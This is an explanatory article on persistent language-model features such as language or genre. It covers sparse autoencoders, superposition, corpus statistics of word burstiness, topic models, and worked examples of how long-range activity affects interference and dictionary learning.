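# Language Model Features That Stay Active Through a Whole Document

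## What a persistent feature is

A persistent feature is a property of text that a language model represents internally. It is rare across a large collection of documents but stays active for a long stretch once it appears. Typical examples are "this text is French", "this is Python code" and "this is a legal document". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have mostly described features one word at a time, as though each word's features were independent of those of the words before it. Since 2025, several groups have measured how far persistent features depart from this description and built tools that account for persistence.

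A news article about a French court's ruling against a program that copies websites might introduce the case in English, quote two paragraphs of the judgment in French, add a linking sentence or two, print the program's Python code, and finish in English. A language model processes the article as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, the article is 1,000 tokens long and fits in the model's context window, the run of tokens it can process at once.

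| Property of the text | Tokens at which its feature should be active | Share of the article |
|---|---|---|
| English prose | 1–400, 601–650, 801–1,000 | 65% |
| French | 401–600 | 20% |
| Python code | 651–800 | 15% |
| Legal dispute | 1–650, 801–1,000 | 85% |
| Comma | about 40 scattered tokens | 4% |

The points where features turn on and off are less exact than they appear in the table. The model reads from left to right, so at token 401 it may have seen only "Le" from the new passage, which could also begin a name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature for DNA sequences that may not activate on the first few tokens of a sequence. It is also debatable whether "legal dispute" should turn off during the code, since it becomes relevant again at token 801.

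### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, and every layer adds to it. This vector is called the residual stream. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being written in French, and most researchers think of it as a direction in the space of these vectors. The further a token's vector points along the French direction, the more strongly the French feature is active at that token.

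A model may have many more properties to represent than its vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another. If the French and Python directions have an overlap of 0.1, French at strength 10 adds 1 to the reading for Python. These errors stay small as long as few features are active at any one token, and a threshold can remove most of them.

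Researchers try to recover the features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds the model's activations (the vectors at some layer) from a few active entries, called latents, in a large learned dictionary. Latents need not match the model's features one to one. For example, Bricken and colleagues looked at latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096, trained on the same model, base64 text was split among three latents, one more active on letters and another on digits. Each of the three turns on and off even though the text is base64 throughout, so measurements of how long latents stay active depend partly on the dictionary.

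L0 is the number of latents active at one token, averaged over tokens. It depends on settings the researchers choose. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained standard SAEs in which about 20 of 16,384 latents are active at a time. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses dictionaries of ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents, with an L0 in the hundreds. In both cases, the active share is around 1% or less. Most SAEs are per-token dictionaries, which encode each position separately. A variant, the temporal dictionary, uses more than one position of the same text in training or encoding.

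### Two densities

Two measures distinguish a persistent feature from a merely rare one. Corpus density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which the feature is active. Within-document density is the same share, counted only in documents where the feature is active at least once.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, each 1,000 tokens long, ten documents are in French. The French feature is on at 95% of the tokens in those ten and nowhere else, so its within-document density is 95%. It is on at 9,500 of the corpus's million tokens, so its corpus density is 0.95%. If a token is picked at random from a document in which the feature was on earlier, the chance that the feature is on at that token is 95%, because the document must be in French. If every token were an independent draw, the earlier activity would be irrelevant and the chance would be 0.95%, a hundred times lower.

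If activations were independent, the same 9,500 active tokens would also be spread across almost every document, about nine or ten in each, and no document would look French.

Real features can come close to the idealised case. Only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data are in Arabic script, and their main Arabic latent is active at every token of one short Arabic passage they display. But 19% of the tokens on which it is active are not in Arabic script, and it fires only weakly on most of these. Such stray activity can sharply lower within-document density while barely changing corpus density. If the French feature in the example fired just once in each of ten English documents, its within-document density would fall from 95% to about 48%, because the calculation would now include ten documents in which it is almost entirely inactive.

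So in practice the measure needs a threshold or a set of documents chosen in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses both. It computes how often each latent is active in each single-language corpus, and keeps only latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one corpus.

### The simplest model of persistence

A document can also be the wrong unit for measuring persistence. In the court article, French covers 20% of the tokens, so a French feature would have a low within-document density even though it should stay on for 200 tokens without a break. A token-by-token description avoids this problem. The simplest is a two-state Markov chain, in which the feature is either off or on and its next state depends only on its present one. At each token, an off feature switches on with probability a, and an on feature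 switches off with probability b.

Over a long text, the feature must switch on as often as it switches off. If its density is d, then (1 − d)a = db, which gives d = a/(a + b). A run of activity ends with probability b at each token, so its mean length is 1/b. Suppose the feature is on at one token, and let p be the chance that it is on n tokens later. One token after that, the chance is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, so each further token multiplies the difference between p and d by 1 − a − b. The correlation between the feature's states at two tokens n apart is therefore (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

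With a density of 1% and a mean run of 500 tokens, b is 0.002 and a is about 0.00002, so the feature stays off for an average of 49,500 tokens between runs. The correlation is about 0.82 at a lag of 100 tokens, 0.36 at 500 and 0.13 at 1,000. If the feature is on now, the chance that it is on 100 tokens later is also about 82%, compared with a base rate of 1%. A feature's timescale is the number of tokens over which its activity fades back to its average level. By the usual convention, this is the lag at which the correlation falls to 37% (one over e), which is about 495 tokens here.

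Draws are independent when a and b add up to 1. The correlation is then zero at every lag, and the mean run is 1/(1 − d), or 1.01 tokens for a density of 1%. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) uses this formula as the baseline for judging the runs of real latents.

Run length is very sensitive to missed tokens, though. Suppose the language of the text follows the chain just described, but a latent detects French at only 95% of the French tokens and misses the rest at random. Its mean unbroken run drops from 500 tokens to about 19, while its correlation at lag 100 drops only from 0.82 to 0.78. Cagnetta and Acevedo, who define persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which a latent is active, found such lapses in practice. For a typical latent, 5–11% of runs end with the latent inactive for exactly one token before it becomes active again. Allowing for such gaps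 lengthened the mean run of a layer by 10–44%.

The typical run is still short. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the mean unbroken run grew with depth from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens, averaged over the thousand latents active on the most tokens. Lengthening 1.8 tokens by 44% still gives fewer than three. Most latents are not persistent. Luo and colleagues likewise found many features with short timescales and a small number with long ones, which are the features that matter here.

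Another weakness of the chain is that its correlations decay exponentially, at a single rate. Text is hierarchical, with sentences nested inside paragraphs and paragraphs inside chapters. Cagnetta and Acevedo cite earlier work showing that such structure typically makes correlations decay as a power law, which is much slower at long range. The chain is therefore best used as a baseline for comparison, since it relates density, run length and memory in one formula, and not as a model of how language behaves over thousands of tokens.

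### Dense features and scattered features

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens in almost any text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of all tokens. Some of the dense latents it identifies follow a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others depend on the token's part of speech. Such a latent can be common without being persistent. If it is active on 30% of the tokens in every document, its two densities are equal, and its earlier activity in a document doesn't help predict whether it is active now.

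The dense latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding latents are a borderline case. They occur especially in the middle layers, activate in long consecutive chunks, and seem to represent whatever the passage is about. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Their long runs resemble those of a persistent feature, but their corpus density is far too high, and their meaning seems to change from document to document. Evidence about them is relevant to how long activity lasts, but hardly at all to rare features such as "French".

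Scattered features are easier to confuse with persistent ones, because they are also rare in the corpus and concentrated in a few documents. Bricken and colleagues distinguish context features, such as those for DNA or base64, from token-in-context features, such as one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If 1% of documents are mathematical and "the" makes up 5% of their tokens, the feature's corpus density is 0.05%. Once the feature has been on in a document, its chance of being on at a later token is 5%. That is a hundred times what independence would predict, the same factor as for French, because the factor depends only on how few documents contain the feature.

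The mathematical "the" feature has a within-document density of 5% and runs of a single token. The correlation between its activity at two positions in the same document is about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for the French feature. A persistent feature combines low corpus density with high within-document density and long runs of activity. A feature can be rare in the corpus or recur within a document without being persistent.

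### Does persistence break the theory, or the tools?

The theory of superposition relies on few features being active at once. Persistence does not obviously conflict with this, since a French feature with a corpus density of 1% is active on the same share of tokens whether they come in long blocks or are scattered. But if two features with overlapping directions both stay active through a passage, the same interference recurs for hundreds of tokens in a row. If the features activated independently at each token, the interference would vary from one token to the next. Whether this matters depends on which independence assumptions the theory requires.

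*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that the standard SAE training objective amounts to assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token. In the models the paper examined, however, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. An SAE trained under this false assumption can still find the right latents. If the activation at token 450 already encodes that the text is French, for example, it contains the information the SAE needs to detect this. How often that happens, and what an SAE gains from also using the neighbouring tokens, are empirical questions.

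## Evidence from text that topics, languages and genres come in long runs

Researchers were measuring how words recur in text decades before anyone looked for features inside language models. They again tested the assumption of independence, this time between words. If it holds, the number of times a word appears in a document follows a Poisson distribution. For a word that appears θ times per document on average, the probability that it appears exactly k times in one document is e⁻ᶿθᵏ/k!, and the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − e⁻ᶿ.

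### Words that cluster in documents

Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)* (1995), compared this prediction with 85,432 Associated Press (AP) news stories from 1989, about 50 million words. They chose 53 words that each appeared just over 1,000 times, so that frequency could not explain any differences between them. "Somewhat" appeared 1,013 times in 979 stories, where a Poisson distribution predicts about 1,007 stories. "Boycott" appeared 1,009 times in only 676 stories, where the prediction is about 1,003. In each of the five years they checked, more stories used "boycott" several times than the Poisson distribution predicts.

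A formula by Slava Katz fit better. It assumes that a share α of stories are relevant to the word and that the rest can't contain it. Among the relevant stories, the expected number of uses varies around an average of β. For "boycott", Church and Gale's counts give an α of about 2.4% and a β of about 0.49. Once a story has used the word, the chance that it does so again is β/(1 + β), or 33%, compared with 0.6% under the Poisson distribution. For "somewhat", α is much higher, at about 34%.

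Relevance here is a hidden variable that takes one value per story and affects every word in it. Church and Gale suggested topic, author, genre and style as candidates. Their companion paper, *Poisson mixtures* (1995), adds that word rates also differ between sections and paragraphs, so such variables can also change within a document. *Distribution of content words and phrases in text and language modelling* (Katz, 1996) studied multi-word technical terms in about 13,000 technical documents, 100 million words in total. Katz modelled how a term spreads across documents separately from how it recurs within one, which is similar to the distinction between a feature's corpus density and its within-document density.

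Church's *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000) measures recurrence most directly. He split each AP story in half and compared how often a word appeared in the second half when it had appeared in the first and when it had not. He called the increase in probability "adaptation". The figures below are for 1990.

| Word | Share of all stories with the word in the second half | If it was in the first half | If it was not |
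|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.8% | 71% | 0.3% |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 0.7% |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.9% |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 5.9% |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but one mention of "Kennedy" raises the chance of another far more than one mention of "except" does. Across the vocabulary, a word's frequency strongly affected the chance of a first mention but had little effect on the chance of a second. A first mention raised the chance of another most for distinctive surnames and technical terms, and least for function words and ordinary first names. Changing where the stories were split, from 5% to 95% of the way through, changed the results by about a factor of two, much less than the ninetyfold rise for "Noriega".

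Church's test of related words suggests that a story's topic affects which words appear in it, beyond writers' tendency to repeat words they have just used. He used the first half of each story as a search query and collected its "neighbours", words that appeared in the best-matching documents but not in the first half itself. In 1991, "peace" appeared in the second half of 6.2% of the stories where it was a neighbour, about seven times the 0.9% rate in stories where it was neither a neighbour nor in the first half.

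Church also found that the use of "said" varies by genre. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of American English, many press and fiction samples contain the word more than 15 times, while some academic ones hardly use it. The method, which splits each document in half, did badly on articles that summarise the day's or year's news, because the second half is almost never about the same subject as the first. It also can't show where the subject changes.

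### Bursts and lulls

Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, avoided the problem by ignoring document boundaries. They took about 200 million words from talk.origins, an online discussion group about evolution and creationism, and ordered the posts chronologically, keeping threads together. For each of the 2,128 words that appeared more than 10,000 times, they measured the gaps between successive uses.

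If words were drawn independently, the gaps between uses of a word would follow an exponential distribution. Altmann and colleagues found that a stretched exponential fits much better. Under this distribution, the share of gaps longer than τ words is exp(−aτᵝ), where β lies between 0 and 1 and a is set by the word's frequency. (This β is unrelated to Katz's.) The distribution is exponential when β is 1, and lower values mean that uses come in tighter bursts with longer lulls between them. "Theory" and "also" each appear about once every 820 words, but the fitted β is 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". The fitted curves imply the following gaps.

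| | β | Gaps under 100 words | Gaps over 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1 | 11% | 0.8% |
| "also" | 0.85 | 16% | 1.6% |
| "theory" | 0.46 | 43% | 4.6% |

The shares under 100 words are rough because the curve fits poorly below about 50 words, where grammar and local phrasing dominate.

Altmann and colleagues sorted words by meaning into four classes: names of entities ("Darwin", "Africa"), ordinary predicates ("blue", "religion"), operators ("everyone", "believe") and higher-level operators ("hence", "the"). Names were the most bursty and higher-level operators the least. Class accounted for 32% of the variance in burstiness (β), and frequency for 26%. The usual division into content words and function words was too coarse, because verbs such as "give" and "seem" were about as evenly spread as many function words. The stretched exponential also fitted two novels, another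 discussion group, the 2008 US presidential debates and Newton's *Principia*, whose technical vocabulary made it the burstiest of the five.

To explain the curve, they proposed a model in which the chance of using a word depends only on the distance since its last use. For "theory", the chance falls by about 71% as that distance grows from 100 words to 1,000. The model does not explain why short gaps between uses tend to follow short gaps in real text. This correlation is small but fades slowly, and a natural explanation is a topic that outlasts any single gap. Pierrehumbert (2012) writes in *Burstiness of Verbs and Derived Nouns* that people who raise a topic go on elaborating it until the next topic shift.

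### Topic models

Topic models turn this explanation into a procedure for generating text. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so a geology topic gives high probability to words like "mineral". To generate a document, LDA first draws a set of topic proportions, such as 80% law and 20% computing. For each word, it then draws a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic.

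The words in an LDA document are independent once the topic proportions are known. A reader who doesn't know the proportions can learn about them from the early words and use that to predict later words better. Seeing "Noriega" makes a topic about Panama more likely, which raises the chance of seeing "Noriega" again or "canal" later in the document.

However, LDA doesn't model runs within a document, because it ignores word order and assigns the same probability to a document after its words are shuffled. Applied to the court article, it could learn that 20% of the words are French but not that they all fall between tokens 401 and 600. LDA keeps the topic proportions fixed for the whole document but draws a new topic for each word, so a feature that tracked the proportions would stay active throughout, while one that tracked the current word's topic would turn on and off.

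Grammatical class changes faster than topic. *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, 2004) combines a topic model with a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden word classes from one word to the next. Most classes, such as prepositions or pronouns, produce words directly, but the words in one class, used for content words, come from the topic model. In "network used for images", the hidden Markov model selects that class for the first and last words, and the topic model supplies "network" and "images".

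They trained the combined model on the Brown Corpus alone and on Brown plus 37,651 educational documents. Plain LDA filled its topics with words like "the" and "of". The combined model moved most of these into syntactic classes and left topics such as "blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs". It also gave both collections a higher probability than LDA or the hidden Markov model did, so neither document-long topics nor short-range syntax was enough alone. LDA beat the hidden Markov model on the smaller collection and lost to it on the larger one.

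Which words count as topical depends on the collection. When Griffiths and colleagues trained the model on 1,713 machine-learning papers, "model", "algorithm" and "network" ended up in the syntactic classes, because nearly every paper uses them. Similarly, the French article "les" should be spread evenly through a French collection but would be extremely bursty in a collection that is 1% French. This is only indirect evidence for long runs of a language, since neither Church nor Altmann and colleagues measured how long a French passage lasts inside English text.

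### Why a next-word predictor should track the topic

A language model is trained to predict the next token, without labels for what each document is about. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why the model should learn to infer this anyway. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most likely continuation.

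In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, drawn once, which governs how its tokens follow one another. The best possible prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | concept, context) × p(concept | context)

The second factor is the probability of each concept given the text so far. A model that predicts perfectly must behave as though it had computed this probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same account to large language models.

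Evidence about the concept accumulates quickly. Suppose that 1% of documents are in French, so the odds before the first token are 1 to 99, and that each token is three times as likely in French text as in other text. Each token then multiplies the odds by 3. The probability of French is 8% after two tokens, 45% after four and 88% after six. After ten tokens, the odds are 59,049 to 99, or about 600 to 1, and further tokens can barely raise the probability. A variable that tracks this probability should rise and then level off.

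The logarithm of the odds, by contrast, would rise by the same amount with every token if documents never changed language, so a model that stored log-odds would show a steady climb. After 200 French tokens, it would also take 196 tokens of equally strong contrary evidence to bring the probability below one half.

Documents sometimes change language, which limits how high the odds that the text is French can go. In the two-state chain described earlier, where French passages last 500 tokens on average, the odds level off at about 1,000 to 1. Six contrary tokens are then enough to bring the probability below one half. A good predictor should therefore give a persistent property a high probability during a passage, but lower it within a few tokens when the passage ends.

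A constant ratio of 3 is a simplification, since one distinctive French word can be enough to identify the language, while a comma is almost no evidence. Evidence for a topic should build up more slowly than evidence for a language, because function words are nearly useless for telling topics apart.

Xie and colleagues tested their account on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text built from five concepts. Transformers trained on this text learned in context, and did better with more and longer examples. A four-layer transformer trained on only one of the concepts did not learn in context, and neither did one trained on random transitions between tokens. So the training data needed documents with different underlying concepts, not just varied token sequences.

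### From a persistent property to a persistent direction

This argument is about what a model predicts, not how it stores the information. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) examined a model's internal vectors. They trained a small transformer on 100-word documents generated by LDA, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's vectors as input, to recover each document's topic proportions. In the easiest setting, the probe identified the main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for LDA itself. In the hardest, the figures were 71% and 80%. Probes also recovered topic proportions from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT on natural text, with LDA's estimates as the target.

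The probe's input was one vector per document, either the last token's or the average over all tokens, whichever worked better. Its success shows that the topic can be recovered by the end of the document, but not that one direction was active at every token. An average could reveal the topic even if each token's vector contained only weak evidence of it, such as the identity of the word at that position.

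A transformer also needs a running record less than some other networks do. At each position it can use the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it could work out the topic afresh whenever a prediction depends on it. By the reasoning of Griffiths and colleagues, predictions depend on the topic mainly when the next word is a content word. A topic feature computed this way would switch off wherever grammar alone determines the next word, so its runs might last only a token or two, even in a document that stays on one topic. Alternatively, the model could represent the topic with many narrower features, each active on a different word, like the ones for "the" in mathematical prose.

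## What the toy model of superposition assumes, and what persistence changes

The standard theory of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose experiments use artificial features. The paper draws each sample independently, so these features don't persist across samples. This matters only for results that depend on that independence.

### The model

Each sample is a list x of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W is therefore the direction that stores feature i. The network then tries to recover the features:

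x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of offsets, called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, which determines how much j interferes with the reading of i. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², averaged over samples, which is the squared error with each feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, +1 and −1. If the first feature is active at 0.6 and the second is off, the network stores 0.6. It then computes 0.6 for the first feature and −0.6 for the second, and the ReLU changes the −0.6 to zero, so both values are correct. Errors arise only when both features are active. If they are active at 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the network stores 0.1 and recovers 0.1 for the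 first and 0 for the second.

If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, this arrangement has an expected loss of p²/3. Storing one feature and replacing the other with its average value has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. When p is 1%, sharing the dimension gives about a hundredth of the loss, and it remains the better choice until p reaches 57%.

The ReLU is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two features that share one dimension become very rare, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance.

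The trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* behave as this example suggests. One experiment used five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

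### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

"Toy Models of Superposition" states three assumptions about features: they are sparse, they outnumber the neurons, and they vary in importance. Its sampling procedure adds two independence assumptions. Three of these five assumptions are relevant to persistence.

| Assumption | What it means | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity at one token | Few features are active at once | A feature for position in the sentence is active on a third of all tokens |
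| Independence between features at one token | One feature's activity is no guide to another's | Features for French grammar and French spelling are active together |
| Independence between successive tokens | Activity at one token is no guide to activity at the next | The French feature stays on for 200 tokens |

The last of these assumptions is the only one that persistence violates by definition. Suppose 10,000 features each follow their own two-state chain, with a density of 1% and a mean run of 500 tokens. At any one token, about 100 of them are active, and each is active independently of the others, even though the active set barely changes from one token to the next. Conversely, shuffling all the token vectors in a corpus would make successive vectors independent, but the features for French grammar and French spelling would still be active together.

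The researchers relaxed independence between features in some of their experiments. They could not relax independence between tokens, because their model has no sequence.

### Why persistence alone doesn't change the best arrangement

Tokens in real text are clearly not independent. Luo and colleagues found that the persistence of SAE latents was still above zero at a lag of 512 tokens, the longest they tested, while in shuffled documents it fell to about zero well before that. But this dependence doesn't change which arrangement of features is best in the toy model.

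Write ℓ(x) for the loss on one sample, given some W and b. Over a text of T tokens, the expected average loss is

(1/T) × (E[ℓ(x₁)] + E[ℓ(x₂)] + … + E[ℓ(x_T)])

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. If each token, taken alone, has the same distribution, the average expected loss per token is E[ℓ(x)], the expected loss on a single draw, and correlation between tokens does not affect it. The W and b that are best for independent draws are therefore also best for features that stay on for 500 tokens at a time, if the distribution at a single token is the same. The same reasoning applies to the reconstruction error of a per-token SAE, which is also a sum over single tokens.

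This argument is about the optimum, which persistence can still make harder to find. For the chain with a density of 1% and a mean run of 500 tokens, a million consecutive tokens give about as precise an estimate of the density as 1,000 independent ones. A network trained on a few long documents at a time could go many steps without any French and then see little else. Studies of the toy model avoid this problem by generating unlimited data. For example, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) drew a new random batch at each of 30,000 training steps in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*.

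The argument also assumes that the network must recover each token's features from that token's vector alone. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it might store "French" more accurately at some tokens than at others. The toy model can't represent this, because its importance weights are fixed in advance.

### Features with a common cause

In practice, persistence usually comes with other changes. For example, a French passage activates a whole group of features, which changes the distribution of features at a single token and can therefore change the best arrangement.

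Suppose 1% of documents are in French, and two features are each active on half the tokens in those documents, independently of each other, and nowhere else. Each is then active on 0.5% of all tokens. If they were independent across the whole corpus, both would be active on 0.0025% of tokens, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. If the network stored them in opposite directions, its loss would come entirely from the tokens where both are active, so the loss would also be a hundred times higher than if the features were independent.

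In the extreme case, the two features always turn on together, though at unrelated strengths. If they have only one dimension, storing them in opposite directions now gives a loss of p/3, slightly more than giving up one feature. Storing their sum and estimating each feature as half of it gives a loss of only p/12.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports experiments with correlated features of this kind. With two pairs and two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles so that they didn't interfere. With three pairs, there was too little room for that, so the networks placed partners side by side. When the density rose above about 5%, pairs began to merge, each into a single direction that stored the sum of its two features. By about 25%, all three pairs had merged.

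Similarly, a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features represented the features within each group in nearly perpendicular directions. If language models do the same, the features of a French passage would barely interfere with one another. They would overlap mostly with features of other kinds of text, which are usually off. The researchers suggested that simpler methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), might then work within one narrow kind of text. They doubted that this would be enough for safety claims, which have to cover every input.

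A common cause can also change how many features are active. For example, a legal argument may activate many more features than a list of dates does. Guo and colleagues studied this with 10,000 equally important features. When the features were independent, networks below a critical width left some out entirely. This critical width grew with the average number of active features. With an average of 50 active, networks with 350 or more dimensions stored all 10,000.

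They then made the number of active features vary more from sample to sample while keeping its average constant. This raised the critical width. In networks above that width, it also raised the loss, at first in proportion to the variance in the number of active features. This is probably because the error increases more on samples with many active features than it decreases on samples with few. The noise in each reading has a variance proportional to the number of active features, so the total error on the active features grows with the square of that number. The square is 400 for a sample with 20 active features, but the average of the squares is 500 for two samples with 10 and 30.

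More variation isn't always worse. If all 10,000 features could only turn on together, a single direction would be enough to record whether they were on. After setting the number of active features, Guo and colleagues chose which ones at random, so their experiment tests the effect of crowding but not the effect of particular features tending to appear together.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced artificial correlations with those of real text. After removing common words such as prepositions, they used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as features. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs), and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. An autoencoder of the same form as the toy model compresses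 these 10,000 values, typically into 200 to 1,000 numbers, and then recovers them.

This design removes word order but keeps the effect of a shared subject. A word that appears once in 20 records counts as present in the whole sample, as though its feature had stayed on throughout. Similar structure appeared in a second corpus, OpenWebText, with samples of 10 records. Because the corpus and the sample length both changed, the comparison doesn't show how sample length affects the results.

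Before the ReLU, the reading for word i is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction for that word. The middle term is interference from other words. In the original theory it is noise, but if related words have overlapping directions, it can supply part of the signal. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so "December" tends to raise the reading for "Christmas" where "Christmas" is in fact present. When "Christmas" is the only active word, the network recovers it at 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Christmas", the other words improve its reading. If related words appear without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

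Rarer words depend on their context even more. The network explains over half the variance of "Beatles" in real passages but almost none when the word appears alone. Testing the direction for "Beatles" in isolation would suggest that the network hardly stores the word.

Three conditions favour this arrangement:

- **A few shared patterns explain most of the variation.** If the correlations have no more independent patterns than the network has dimensions, even a linear network can recover every feature exactly. Interference then supplies precisely the missing part of each reading, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.
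- **Dimensions are scarce.** Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a network with 800.
- **Training penalises large weights.** Filtering out interference requires directions of roughly unit length, so the squared weights add up to about n. Projecting onto the shared patterns requires a total of only m. Adding this penalty, called weight decay, brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions.

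One network can contain both arrangements. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while recovering another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder.

These findings fit with the earlier experiments, where correlated features also took similar directions when the model ran short of dimensions. For persistent features, they suggest that overlap between "French" and other properties common in French documents could make each easier to read. The overlap would probably also make them harder to read in unusual settings, such as a single French sentence in an English recipe.

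Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on windows of 512 tokens to predict, at each position, which words had appeared so far. Once a word appears, its target stays on until the end of the window. The network developed the same clusters and arranged the months in a circle, as the autoencoder had. But because every target is persistent and the experiment has no control with equally common targets that come and go at random, it can't separate the effect of persistence from that of words appearing together.

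No published study appears to have trained the toy model on features with realistic runs and compared it with such a control. Shi and colleagues do discuss the idea in their survey, in a subsection on "temporal superposition" within a discussion of computation. Synthetic benchmarks for temporal dictionaries also use features that last, but they test whether a dictionary can recover the features, not how a network arranges them. A network that has access to only one token at a time should give the same result with or without runs, so the experiment would be more informative with a network that can use earlier tokens.

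### Features that never appear together

Some persistent features are close to mutually exclusive, such as one for French prose and one for code in the programming language Go. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks represented features that could never be active together as opposite directions. Guo and colleagues explain why. Adding a feature opposite one that the network already stores brings a benefit proportional to the new feature's density and a harm proportional to the probability that both are active at once. If that probability is zero, the "French" and "Go" features can share a dimension without harm.

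When mutually exclusive features vary in strength, at most 2m of them can share m dimensions if every strength is to be recovered exactly, because no two directions may have a positive overlap. If each feature has only one strength when it is on, biases remove this limit. Any number of mutually exclusive features can then be placed around a circle in two dimensions, with thresholds set so that only the active one gets through. This works only if there is little noise, because neighbouring directions become harder to tell apart as more features are added.

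In the toy model, it matters whether two features share a token, not whether they share a document. The court article contains both French and Python, but at different tokens, so the network could still recover each feature perfectly if the two had opposite directions. However, a reader that averages over the whole article would combine French at +1 for 200 tokens with Python at −1 for 150. The average is 0.05, which looks like a faint trace of French and no Python. Features that never share a document don't cancel in this way.

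Features in real text are also not perfectly exclusive. A Go program may have comments in French, and if the Go and French features had opposite directions and were equally active in those comments, they would cancel out.

### Interference that doesn't average out

Averaging over tokens normally reduces noise, but it does little to reduce interference from a persistent feature. Suppose the French direction overlaps another feature's direction by 0.1, and French is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens. The error in the other feature's reading is 0.1 on those tokens and zero on the rest. This error has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.01.

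If French is active independently at each token, averaging the error over a 500-token document reduces its standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.01/√500, or about 0.0004. If French is either on or off for the whole document, the standard deviation of the average stays at 0.01, about 22 times as large. The two-state chain with a mean run of 500 tokens gives 0.0085, which is only slightly better.

In the independent case, a typical document contains about five affected tokens, and its average error is close to 0.001. In the persistent case, 99 out of 100 documents have no error, and the remaining one has an error of 0.1 at every token. The bias can cancel the mean of the interference, as Guo and colleagues note, but not an error that is present in one document and absent from the next.

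An error of 0.1 is small compared with a signal of 1, but many features may overlap. With 1,000 such features, whose overlaps are positive or negative at random, the spread of the total error at a single token is about 0.3. Averaging over 500 tokens reduces this spread to 0.014 if the features are independent over time, but leaves it at 0.3 if they last for the whole document. The toy model's loss is the same in both cases because the error at any single token is equally large. The difference matters for methods that pool tokens, such as the versions of Zhang and colleagues' topic probe that used a document's average vector.

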